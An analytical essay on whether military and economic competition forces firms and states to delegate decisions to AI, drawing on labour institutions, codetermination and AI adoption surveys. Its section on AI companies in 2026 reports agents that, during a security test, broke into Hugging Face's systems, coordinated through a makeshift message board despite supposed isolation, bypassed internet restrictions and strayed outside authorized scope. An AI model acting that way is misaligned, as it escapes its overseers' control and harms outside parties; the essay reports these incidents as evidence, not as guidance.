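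Siam's location may have mattered more than its reforms. Britain held Burma, France held Indochina, and in 1896 the two powers agreed not to send troops into central Siam, which lay between their colonies. In *State Death*, Fazal allows for such exceptions, in which something restrains a buffer state's neighbours. The Ottoman government carried out more military reform than Siam and still lost its empire, so Siam's survival shouldn't be treated as proof that its reforms worked.

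### Cost and organization

States often want a rival's methods but cannot adopt them. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that they need both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organizational change, so few countries have them. Rich states will adopt a method that is only expensive, but if it also requires deep organizational change, even some of them will fail, and others will look for an alternative such as an alliance with a stronger power.

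Nineteenth-century China could afford modern guns and built arsenals to make them, but a conscript army would have required changing the relationship between the court, the provinces and the villages. Conscription needed much less equipment than a battleship, but it threatened more of the people who held power. In the Ottoman Empire, the Janissaries had the most to lose from a new army, and they had the weapons to resist it.

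Organizational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz also studied the spread of suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change how it operates. He used a group's age to estimate its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, argue that size is a better measure. Without a measure that is independent of whether an army changed, researchers may infer that it lacked the capacity to change because it did not, which would make the theory impossible to refute.

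### Do states learn from war?

The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that states learn much from war or that war reliably eliminates the weak ones. In *Myths of military revolution*, he disputes the claim that military competition in Europe produced the weapons, tactics and states with which Europeans conquered other continents. He argues that before industrialization, European expeditions overseas lacked the features of this supposed revolution. They were tiny compared with European armies and seldom fought in the European way. Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to the powerful states of Asia.

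Governments have difficulty learning from war because they fight few battles and the outcome of each has many causes. A ruler who loses may blame his cannon, his generals or, as many did in this period, the will of God, and may then copy the wrong thing. Sharman also thinks that opponents who imitated European methods often became easier to defeat, while those who avoided open battle caused Europeans more lasting trouble. If he is right, effective competition would make armies less alike.

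Sharman probably understates European advantages. By the 1790s the British East India Company controlled the taxes of Bengal and had more revenue than any Indian state. This money and British sea power helped it defeat Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build a modern navy. His argument also concerns the period before industrialization, whereas Japan and Siam later faced steamships and modern artillery. Japanese officials who saw the American squadron in 1853 could see that their country was behind.

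### What armies copy

Armed forces are adopting AI for fear of falling behind. Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) calls for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to become an "AI-first" force, in an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target. These are statements of policy, and soldiers in combat may keep more or less control than ministries intend.

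Fear of defeat has put the most pressure on governments to change what an enemy can exploit directly, such as the number of trained soldiers and the money to supply them. It has put much less pressure on them to change who governs or how employers treat their workers. Prussia and France both had mass conscription, though one had a king and the other a president. In the small European states that Katzenstein studied, the experience or threat of occupation even helped bring unions and employers together, which made those countries less like liberal market economies.

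Within that narrow range, military competition can exert much stronger pressure than trade does. A country can keep an inefficient labour law for decades and repeal it later, but if it waits too long to reform its army, it may lose the power to decide such matters for itself. Even a small chance of conquest can therefore justify expensive and unpopular reforms.

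## Does the argument from labour institutions carry over to AI delegation?

Military competition made states copy each other's armies but left many of their other institutions unchanged. People who expect rivalry to force delegation to AI predict a much broader effect, because AI may eventually do almost everything better than people. The survival of German works councils counts against this prediction only if it contradicts a step in the argument for the prediction.

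### The rivalry claim

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, compare a company that refuses to adopt AI with a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. Kulveit and colleagues develop the same argument for firms, governments and culture. It needs five premises:

- Delegating decisions to AI gives a firm or state an advantage.
- The advantage is large.
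- Holdouts cannot make up for it in some other way.
- They therefore lose their position or imitate their rivals.
- They cannot all agree to hold back.

Part of the expected advantage is that a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing, while a new accountant needs years of training. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but face few such obligations for AI. They also expect companies to stop training people for jobs that AI seems likely to take over, so a company that still relies on people might struggle to find good staff.

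The advantage of delegating to AI may grow as more rivals do it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI could speed up combat until officers can no longer follow it. An army that waits for an officer's decision would then lose more than it would against a slower enemy.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives a historical version of the argument. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he says that technology opens doors and competition pushes societies through them. He still thinks people can influence who develops a technology and what they use it for first. Kulveit and colleagues cite his earlier work for the idea that competition constrains outcomes on a large scale, even though anyone can make an uncompetitive choice for a while. The claim is hard to test, because a supporter can always reply that fifty years of codetermination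 is too short a time to count against it.

Agreeing to hold back is difficult because each side gains by breaking the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who would accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war, although every country would be safer if all held back. Kulveit and colleagues expect laws that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost under such a law, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies could end up as those where people have the least influence.

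These arguments are about future systems, and the historical evidence for them is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. The case shows that competition can make a company careless. But a jury later held Ford liable for deaths in these cars, so its carelessness also cost it money.

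### Pressure to delegate and maximal delegation

Even if all five premises hold, competition pushes firms towards the most profitable amount of delegation, which may be less than the maximum. Let *d* be the share of decisions that a firm hands to AI, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its gain is

12*d* − *cd*²

The first term is what the firm gains from faster and cheaper decisions. The second is the cost of the AI's mistakes, which rises more steeply because the firm delegates the easiest decisions first. The best share is 6/*c*, up to a limit of 1. The numbers are invented:

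| Cost of mistakes (*c*) | Best share to delegate | Gain at the best share | Gain from delegating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 3.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 75% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |

A firm that delegates nothing gains nothing, and when *c* is 10 it loses out to competitors, but so does a firm that delegates everything. Firms therefore face pressure to delegate in every row, but maximal delegation pays only in the last. As AI systems make fewer or less costly mistakes, *c* falls and the best share to delegate rises, so firms' choice to keep people in charge today is weak evidence about what they will do with better systems.

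Some people in the industry predict maximum delegation to AI. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a post called *The future of AI is already written*. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this as total technological determinism and argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. For example, a developer might work on tools that help employees rather than agents that replace them. Even if competition makes it impossible to ignore AI altogether, it could still leave that choice open.

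The pressure on governments also varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up technology adoption when competition among states leaves their countries open to attack or coercion. Geopolitical rivalry also makes it easy to portray caution about replacing workers as weakness, according to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026). A government that accepts this view might delegate more than its rivals' strength requires.

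### The counterargument

The argument from labour institutions also depends on several premises, and each of them has to hold:

- Labour institutions were costly for firms.
- Those firms faced intense rivalry.
- The institutions survived in substance.
- Restraint on AI delegation resembles them in the ways that matter.

Employees' board seats have lasted for decades, but they seem to cost firms little, so their survival is weak evidence about whether a very costly rule would last. Industry-wide wages cost some employers more, but many German firms found ways around them. Sweden supports the counterargument better, since collective agreements there still cover nearly all employees.

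German and Swedish exporters faced intense competition, but a German manufacturer that could not match a foreign rival's low wages could switch to products the rival could not make. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, from routine to complex. If they are right, moving to more difficult products would no longer be a way to avoid the competition.

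Labour institutions have only partly survived in substance. The laws lasted, but bargaining coverage and the share of large companies with parity boards fell. If AI delegation followed the same pattern, laws on human oversight would stay in force while the people responsible for oversight approved whatever the system recommended.

Codetermination resembles human oversight of AI in that both make a company wait for people before it acts. Companies could tolerate the delays caused by works councils partly because their rivals also needed time to plan and persuade their own staff. If rivals could reorganize production within minutes, the same delays would put a company at a greater disadvantage.

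The survival of labour institutions is still good evidence that a rule can restrict managers without doing firms much damage. The critics of the 1970s reasoned that because codetermination restricted managers, it must damage firms. It is the same mistake to conclude that human oversight must disappear because it restricts managers. Anyone who predicts that competition will remove human oversight has to show that it costs firms a lot.

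### Why firms needed workers

The most important difference is that labour institutions protected people whom firms needed. Secure jobs and works councils limited what German managers could do, but they also gave workers a reason to learn skills that made them more productive. A rule that keeps people in a process where they add nothing does not have this benefit.

In the race-to-the-bottom game, a country keeps strict labour rules if they bring it a benefit, *b*, of more than 2. Suppose that *b* comes from workers' skills and is proportional to the share of the work people do, with a value of 3 when they do all of it. Once AI does more than a third of the work, *b* falls below 2 and the country does better with lax rules, even though neither the rules nor the foreign competition has changed.

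Workers also defended their institutions by threatening to withhold their labour. Swedish employers signed agreements because strikes could stop their business, and German managers needed skilled staff to cooperate with new methods. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead. The strike at Tesla's Swedish workshops already shows how much this leverage depends on whether a company can find replacements, although Tesla's replacements were people.

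Voters could defend the institutions even if strikers could not. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper compares the future state to a country that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its population. If a government collected most of its revenue from AI companies and relied on automated security forces, voters might keep their formal rights but lose much of their influence.

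*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, objects that people would still own the capital, could tax AI systems' earnings and would remain the main buyers of what the economy produces. It concludes that power would concentrate in a few people's hands rather than pass to AI, unless the AI systems pursued their own goals. This is a serious objection to the idea that everyone loses control, but it is less reassuring for employees, because large shareholders and executives have rarely defended worker representation.

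The difference between workers and AI also depends on timing. As long as firms need skilled people to direct and check AI systems, those people keep some bargaining power. They could use it to obtain rules that outlast the need for their work, as German unions did when they secured laws in the 1950s and 1970s. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) makes the related point that early decisions become hard to reverse once technical standards and expertise build up around them. It also asserts that companies with inclusive internal institutions are more likely to use AI to support their workers, a prediction researchers can test with data on adoption.

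### Falling behind once and falling behind every year

Restraint that makes a country poorer by a fixed amount is very different from restraint that makes it grow more slowly. Suppose that two countries start with the same income. In one case, restraint costs a country 3 percent of its income and leaves its growth unchanged. In the others, its economy grows at 2 percent a year while its rival's grows faster. After *n* years at 2 and 3 percent, its income relative to the rival's is

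(1.02 ÷ 1.03)ⁿ

| How far behind the country is after | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of 3%, same growth | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Growth of 2% against 3% | 9% | 25% | 39% |
| Growth of 2% against 7% | 38% | 76% | 91% |

Labour institutions seem to belong in the first row, if they cost anything at all. Swedish income per person grew faster than American income between 1930 and 2010, so Swedish unions did not cause a growth gap that widened for eighty years. History therefore offers little evidence of what happens to a country that accepts the costs in the second or third row. No country at the technological frontier has grown at 7 percent a year for thirty years, so the third row also assumes that AI will bring unprecedented growth.

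The type of restraint determines which row applies. If a hospital requires a doctor to confirm every diagnosis an AI system makes, it pays for the doctor's time, and the cost stays roughly constant. If a country requires a person to approve every experiment before an AI system runs it, discovery slows, and each delayed discovery delays those that depend on it. A country could therefore keep people in charge of many decisions at moderate cost but lose a great deal by restricting a few others.

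Copying foreign methods limits the damage, but slowly. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for follower countries, copying would reduce the gap after thirty years from 76 percent to about 70 percent, and the gap would eventually level off at about 91 percent. Their estimate comes from a period when a follower could adopt foreign methods without giving up much. A country that restrains delegation can copy a drug or an engine that AI designed abroad, but it would have to drop the restraint to copy a company that runs without human approval.

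In all three cases, the slower country would still be richer than before. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year is about 81 percent larger after thirty years. Its people could reasonably prefer this to faster growth that they couldn't control. But if the rival is hostile, the gap between the two countries matters too, since a country with a quarter of its rival's income would struggle to match the rival's army.

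### Gradual and sudden replacement

A country can survive on a quarter of its rival's income, but a firm with much higher costs than its competitors usually cannot survive. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines how firms staffed by AI might replace firms staffed by people. In its model, a firm's output depends on how competent its members are and how well they coordinate.

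AI can be better than any single worker and still lose to a team. In their main example, a coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which penalizes weakness in either. A coder alone has a competence of

2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 in both has a competence of 4, so it easily beats each person but not the team. Making more copies of it does not help, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

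Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the benefits of dividing the work. When a person and a copy of the AI each cost 1, a human team produces about 13.8 per person at its best size. If the AI's coordination score is 0.80, an AI-only firm produces about 12.2 per copy, and all twelve specialists in the example have jobs. At 0.90, it produces about 15.6 per copy, and none of the specialists do. AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones near 0.85, so a small improvement in the AI can eliminate human firms that showed no sign of decline shortly before.

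Replacement can also happen gradually inside a firm that employs both people and AI. In another example, the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinator and slowly becomes more skilled. As its skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, the number of specialists the firm employs falls steadily from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). Because the decline is gradual, people inside the firm can see it coming.

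Labour institutions are much better suited to the gradual case. A works council can delay a large staff cut and negotiate compensation, but it has no influence over a new competitor. Under German law, a company with four employees and ten thousand AI agents would be too small for a works council or for employee board seats. New companies already account for much of the decline in the reach of Germany's parity boards, so such companies would add to an existing weakness.

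Wage agreements could make sudden replacement more likely. Jobs disappear suddenly in the model by Imas and colleagues because it assumes that people will not work for less than an AI copy costs. If people will accept a quarter of that amount, specialists keep their jobs even against AI that exceeds every human at both tasks, but their pay falls from 4.15 to 0.39. In this model, workers whose union refused such a cut would lose their jobs. The model leaves out benefits and retraining, which Nordic countries use to make job losses bearable.

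Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also counts jobs rather than authority, so an "AI-only" firm in it could still have owners who make every important decision. Current AI agents also coordinate badly. In one study the paper cites, groups of them failed at between 41 and 87 percent of tasks. The paper does show that human firms could stay competitive for a long time and still decline quickly afterwards.

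### What could make restraint affordable

People may still add value to decisions that AI can make faster. A patient may trust a diagnosis more if a doctor stands behind it, and a company whose staff understand its systems can notice when they fail. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that an institution that replaces its trained professionals may be using up its capabilities and mistaking this for efficiency. If so, the most automated firm could do well for a few years and then lose to one that kept its experts. This would be the closest equivalent to the benefit German firms got from secure, skilled workers. But the advantage would last only while human judgment improves the result or customers will pay for it.

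Limits on AI also have an advantage that works councils lack. A country cannot impose works councils on the foreign factories that supply it, but it can regulate decisions that affect people inside its borders, whoever makes them. A law requiring a person to review every refused loan can apply to foreign banks that lend in the country as well as to domestic ones, so the domestic banks do not lose customers by complying. This works for services such as loans, medical care and insurance, but not for ordinary goods exported by an automated factory abroad.

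Common rules within a country can also remove companies' reason to undercut each other. German industry agreements do this for wages, and an industry-wide oversight rule could do it for the cost of human reviewers. Companies would still face foreign rivals, but many that replace workers compete mainly at home.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also optimistic about agreement between countries. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can regulate the companies. Repeated dealings help because a government that breaks an agreement can lose its rivals' cooperation later. The notes also suggest that trustworthy AI could warn leaders where competition was taking them and help them reach a deal. This depends on AI systems telling their users the truth, which the same competition might prevent.

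A small number of AI companies would not necessarily cooperate. The notes also describe a less favourable case, with about twenty leading companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt the models for customers. An agreement among the leaders would then do little to stop the others. Handing decisions to AI may also not be bad, according to the notes. If a system reliably pursued people's interests and judged better than they did, refusing to delegate could be the mistake.

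### What AI companies did in 2026

AI developers are under about as much competitive pressure as any firms today, so their conduct is a useful test. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that safety-minded employees' values would not "stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". They pointed to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 but adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019 to raise money. Safety-focused staff who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which then decided it had to sell products too.

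Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the prediction. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's conduct later that year is harder to reconcile with it. In July, during a security test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues describe about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that improvised a message board, of which some 700 took part in the intrusion. Restrictions at both companies followed over the summer and autumn:

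| 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause regardless of competitors |
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
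| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI describes the August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The wider pause in September came after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

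These decisions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a single delay from a permanent disadvantage. A company that stops for two weeks falls about two weeks behind and can then continue at its old speed, whereas one that promises to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate, whatever its rivals do, may have to stop repeatedly. But because AI now helps to develop AI, even a short pause could set a company back by more than the time it lasts.

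The pauses also served the companies' own interests. A model that attacks other businesses exposes its developer to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. The incidents showed that mistakes cost more than the companies had assumed, and under the delegation formula, even a firm that cares only about money would then delegate less. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies don't always delegate as much as they can, but weaker evidence that a company will accept a lasting loss for safety.

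Delegation inside the companies grew in the meantime. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures are uncertain. But they show that a developer can restrict some training and still delegate more of its research to AI.

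Rivals kept releasing products while OpenAI held back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that this was necessary. On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court.

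## Evidence on AI adoption under strong labour institutions

There are too few leading AI developers to show how labour institutions affect delegation. The firms that buy their products are a better test because they operate under many kinds of labour law. If works councils, dismissal protection and collective agreements slow the adoption of technology, German and Nordic firms should use less AI than American ones. Industrial robots offer an earlier test, since they have been spreading through factories for several decades.

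### Industrial robots

Germany has strong labour institutions and still uses many industrial robots. In 2023 it had 429 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 347 in Sweden and 295 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This is partly because Germany makes a lot of cars and carmakers use a lot of robots. High wages may also have helped, because a robot saves more money when it replaces a well-paid worker. Rehn and Meidner had expected a common wage to push Swedish firms to modernize in much the same way.

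*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Südekum and Woessner, 2021) compares German regions whose industries installed many robots with regions whose industries installed few. Manufacturing employment fell in the exposed regions, but new service jobs made up for the loss. People who already worked in the exposed industries became more likely to stay with their employer, often because they took on new tasks in the same plant. The losses fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. Volkswagen's 2024 agreement also placed more of the burden on young people than on existing workers.

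American workers fared worse than German workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that employment and wages fell in parts of the United States more exposed to robots. Labour institutions may not explain the difference, because Germany also builds robots and exports much of what its robots make. But the German results suggest that a country can protect existing workers and still automate quickly.

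### Workers who use generative AI

Americans use generative AI at work more than Europeans do. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in January and February 2026. In the second round, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job. The European figures ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain.

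The gap in hours is larger. American workers spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. Between the two rounds, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by no more than 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

Some of the gap exists because a larger share of Americans have the kinds of jobs in which AI use is common in every country. Suppose half of American workers are graduates, and 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of other workers use AI. The American rate is then 45 percent. Suppose also that in another country only a quarter of workers are graduates, and 35 percent of all workers use AI. If its graduates and non-graduates used AI at the American rates, its overall rate would be 37.5 percent. In this example,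 education accounts for 7.5 points of the 10-point gap.

Bick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size together. These differences accounted for about 55 percent of the average gap between the United States and the six European countries, and for all of the gap with Sweden. Britain would have had an even lower rate if its workforce and firms had resembled America's.

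Bargaining coverage by itself is a poor guide to how many people use AI. Britain has weaker unions and lower coverage than Sweden, yet its workers use AI less after the adjustment, which counts against blaming labour institutions for low use. France and Italy, however, combine very high coverage with low AI use.

Management practices are a better guide to AI adoption. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewarded individual performance, based promotions on it and acted on poor performance. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. These employers were also more likely to encourage AI use and provide tools. In five of the six countries, differences in encouragement and workforce makeup together accounted for more than 95 percent of the adoption gap, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why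 Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026).

Encouragement explains less than this figure suggests. Employers that have decided to adopt AI will naturally encourage their staff to use it, but that does not explain why American employers made that decision more often. Labour institutions could be part of the reason. A collective agreement that sets pay by grade leaves less room to reward individuals, and strict dismissal rules make it harder to act on poor performance. Adjusting for management practices may therefore also remove some of the effect of labour institutions.

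### The Nordic lead among firms

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees about their use of AI technologies, from text analysis to autonomous robots. The share using at least one rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Denmark, Finland and Sweden, the EU's three Nordic members, had the highest rates in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025).

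| | Firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% |
| Finland | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 35.0% |
| Germany | 26% |
| EU average | 20% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% |
| Poland | 8.4% |
| Romania | 5.2% |

Adoption in the Nordic countries is also growing quickly. The Danish rate rose by 14.5 percentage points in a year. In Finland it reached 55 percent in spring 2026, and 83 percent among firms with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Some of this use may be superficial. Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) notes that many Swedish firms that use AI have no clearly defined purpose for it.

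American firms are hard to place in this ranking because Eurostat does not survey them. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. On that narrower measure, 7 percent of American firms used AI in early 2025, compared with 9 percent in Sweden and an EU average of 4 percent. Bick and colleagues estimate from the European pattern that about 34 percent of American firms would have reported using AI for any purpose if Eurostat had asked them. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, only 17 percent of firms reported using AI. In a separate survey of senior executives, the figure was 78 percent in the United States and 65 percent in Germany.

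The estimates are too far apart to show exactly how Nordic and American firms compare. Still, the Nordic figures make it implausible that strong unions and near-universal collective agreements prevent firms from adopting AI. They do not show that unions promote adoption, because rich countries tend to adopt new technology first, and Poland and Romania differ from Denmark in income and skills as well as in labour institutions.

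### Dismissal protection and the extent of use

Strict dismissal rules could slow AI adoption in some industries without making a whole country lag. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with data on 15 EU countries and 24 industries from 2021 to 2025. They reasoned that strict rules should matter most in industries where people change jobs often, such as restaurants. They measured normal turnover with American data because the rules might affect European turnover.

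The following numbers are invented and show the share of firms using AI:

| | High-turnover industry | Low-turnover industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lax dismissal rules | 20% | 22% |
| Strict dismissal rules | 12% | 20% |

The high-turnover industry is 2 points behind the other under lax rules and 8 points behind under strict rules. The extra 6 points are the method's estimate of the rules' effect.

Cette and colleagues found that strict protection in high-turnover industries was associated with fewer firms using at least three kinds of AI. The estimate was −0.54 in standardized units and statistically significant. For the share of firms using no AI, the estimate was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.17. The positive sign is consistent with strict rules discouraging adoption, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

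The two results may differ because a firm can give its staff a writing assistant without changing who works there, but may want to move or dismiss people when it reorganizes several departments around AI. If so, dismissal protection mainly hinders the second stage, which is also closer to delegation.

However, the method cannot measure the total effect of dismissal protection on a country. If strict rules lowered both figures in the bottom row by another 5 points, the high-turnover industry would still be 8 points behind, so the result would not change. The method would also miss any benefit shared by all industries. Cette and colleagues acknowledge that job protection may encourage firms to train their staff, which could help the firms adopt AI.

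In the study, industries with more computer training and specialists also had fewer firms without AI and more firms with several kinds of it. Before 2025, the main obstacles to extensive use were costs and legal, ethical and privacy concerns. In 2025, they were practical problems, such as a lack of expertise, suitable data or compatible systems. Germany's apprenticeships and Sweden's retraining might help with the lack of expertise, although the study did not test either programme.

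### What German works councils can require

The works council's right to co-decide on monitoring devices covers a great deal of software. The *Works Constitution Act* refers to devices meant to monitor employees, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any device capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. In 2018 the court refused to exempt an ordinary spreadsheet that recorded attendance.

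An employer may therefore need the council's agreement to introduce an AI assistant that logs which employee asked what, and when. If the employer goes ahead without it, a court could order it to stop. The council can use this power to negotiate how long the employer keeps the logs, who may see them and whether managers may use them in appraisals.

The council has to understand the system before it negotiates. Until June 2021, an employer could delay the talks by disputing whether the council needed an expert on AI. The law no longer allows that objection, but the two sides still have to agree on who the expert will be and what the employer will pay.

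The Hamburg labour court showed the limits of these rights in January 2024. A medical technology company had published guidelines that allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser, with accounts they set up themselves. The group works council, which represents employees across a group's companies, asked the court to make the employer block the tool and withdraw the guidelines. The court refused because, although OpenAI might collect data on the employees, their employer could not see it and so could not use it to monitor them. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's agreement.

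The council would probably have had a stronger case if the company had bought licences and run the accounts itself. Its rights therefore depend partly on how the employer provides a tool, even if employees use it the same way.

Works councils can obtain more through negotiation than the law requires. For example, IBM's German companies and their group works council reached a framework agreement on AI that sorts systems by the risk they pose to employees and reserves final decisions about employees for people.

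A works council normally has only the right to be informed and consulted about a model that chooses suppliers or sets prices and records nothing about individual employees. Works councils therefore have more power over AI that monitors employees than over AI that takes over a manager's decisions.

### Worker voice in call centres

Call centres are a good place to study worker voice because companies in different countries use similar software. This software can record every conversation and measure how long each employee talks, pauses and takes to finish a case. Managers can use this information to train or discipline employees.

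Virginia Doellgast's *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012) compares American and German call centres in the telecommunications industry. German works councils used their co-decision rights to restrict the monitoring of individuals and to support jobs with more skill and discretion. American managers monitored workers more closely and relied more on discipline, even in unionised workplaces. But while German councils could limit how companies used software on their own members, they could not always stop companies from moving calls to subcontractors with weaker worker representation and worse conditions.

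Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady found similar limits on newer technology in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), which compares cases from Germany and Norway. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Worker representatives in both countries used data protection law and their rights to participate in company decisions to negotiate restrictions on how managers could use the data the software produced.

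These cases come from companies with well-organized workforces, so they show what strong representatives can achieve, not what happens in a typical firm. The employers kept using the software, but the agreements changed how it affected employees' working lives.

### The Böckler study of digitalization

In October 2026 the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung reported that companies with employees on their boards are ahead in digitalization, the opposite of what we would expect if worker representation slowed down technology. The business scholars Marc Steffen Rapp and Michael Wolff led the study, and the foundation's own institute funded it. As a union body, the foundation has an interest in the result.

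Rapp and Wolff had to account for company size, because codetermined companies are larger than others and large companies adopt technology sooner anyway. In a simple comparison, the effect of size would look like an effect of codetermination. In 2025, 52 percent of large firms in the OECD used AI, compared with 20 percent of all firms with at least ten employees, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

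The researchers therefore matched 252 listed German companies, 111 of which had employee representatives on the board, with 252 companies elsewhere in Europe that had none. Matched companies were in the same industry and similar in size and range of businesses. The researchers then combined four measures for 2010 to 2020: digital technology and patents, the share of revenue from digital products and services, digital skills, and whether the company had a chief digital officer. Companies with employee representatives on the board scored significantly higher.

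The matching makes this better evidence than a comparison of large and small German firms, but a codetermined German company differs from its foreign match in its home country as well as in its board. German engineering firms might hold more digital patents for reasons unrelated to employees' votes. The 141 German companies without employee representatives provide a check, since they would share any general German advantage.

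Appointing a chief digital officer is also a poor measure of whether a company's technology works, and the data end before generative AI came into wide use. The study is therefore useful evidence against the idea that board representation blocks digital change, but weak evidence that representation speeds up AI adoption.

### Use and authority

Most of these figures count people or firms that use AI. The surveys were not designed to measure delegation, which depends on whether a person or the AI makes the decision. One of Eurostat's categories, for example, covers AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. A bank could report using AI in this category whether its staff read a model's advice before granting a loan or the model grants loans by itself.

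The share of workers who report using AI can even fall when a company delegates more to it. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 employees use AI, and the company replaces 20 of these users with an automated system. Of the remaining 80 employees, 20 use AI, so the share of users falls from 40 to 25 percent. Higher AI use among American workers than among German workers therefore does not establish that American firms have given AI more authority.

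In a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized European companies, 42 percent used AI or algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way, according to dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). Most said that people made the decisions, and only 2 percent described decisions as fully automated. Almost half did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. Yet 36 percent of the companies surveyed used such systems to monitor performance and productivity.

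These answers suggest that most smaller European companies had not knowingly handed the final decision to AI by 2026. The survey does not compare companies with and without strong worker representation, so it cannot show whether labour institutions were the reason. Companies may also overstate how much people decide.

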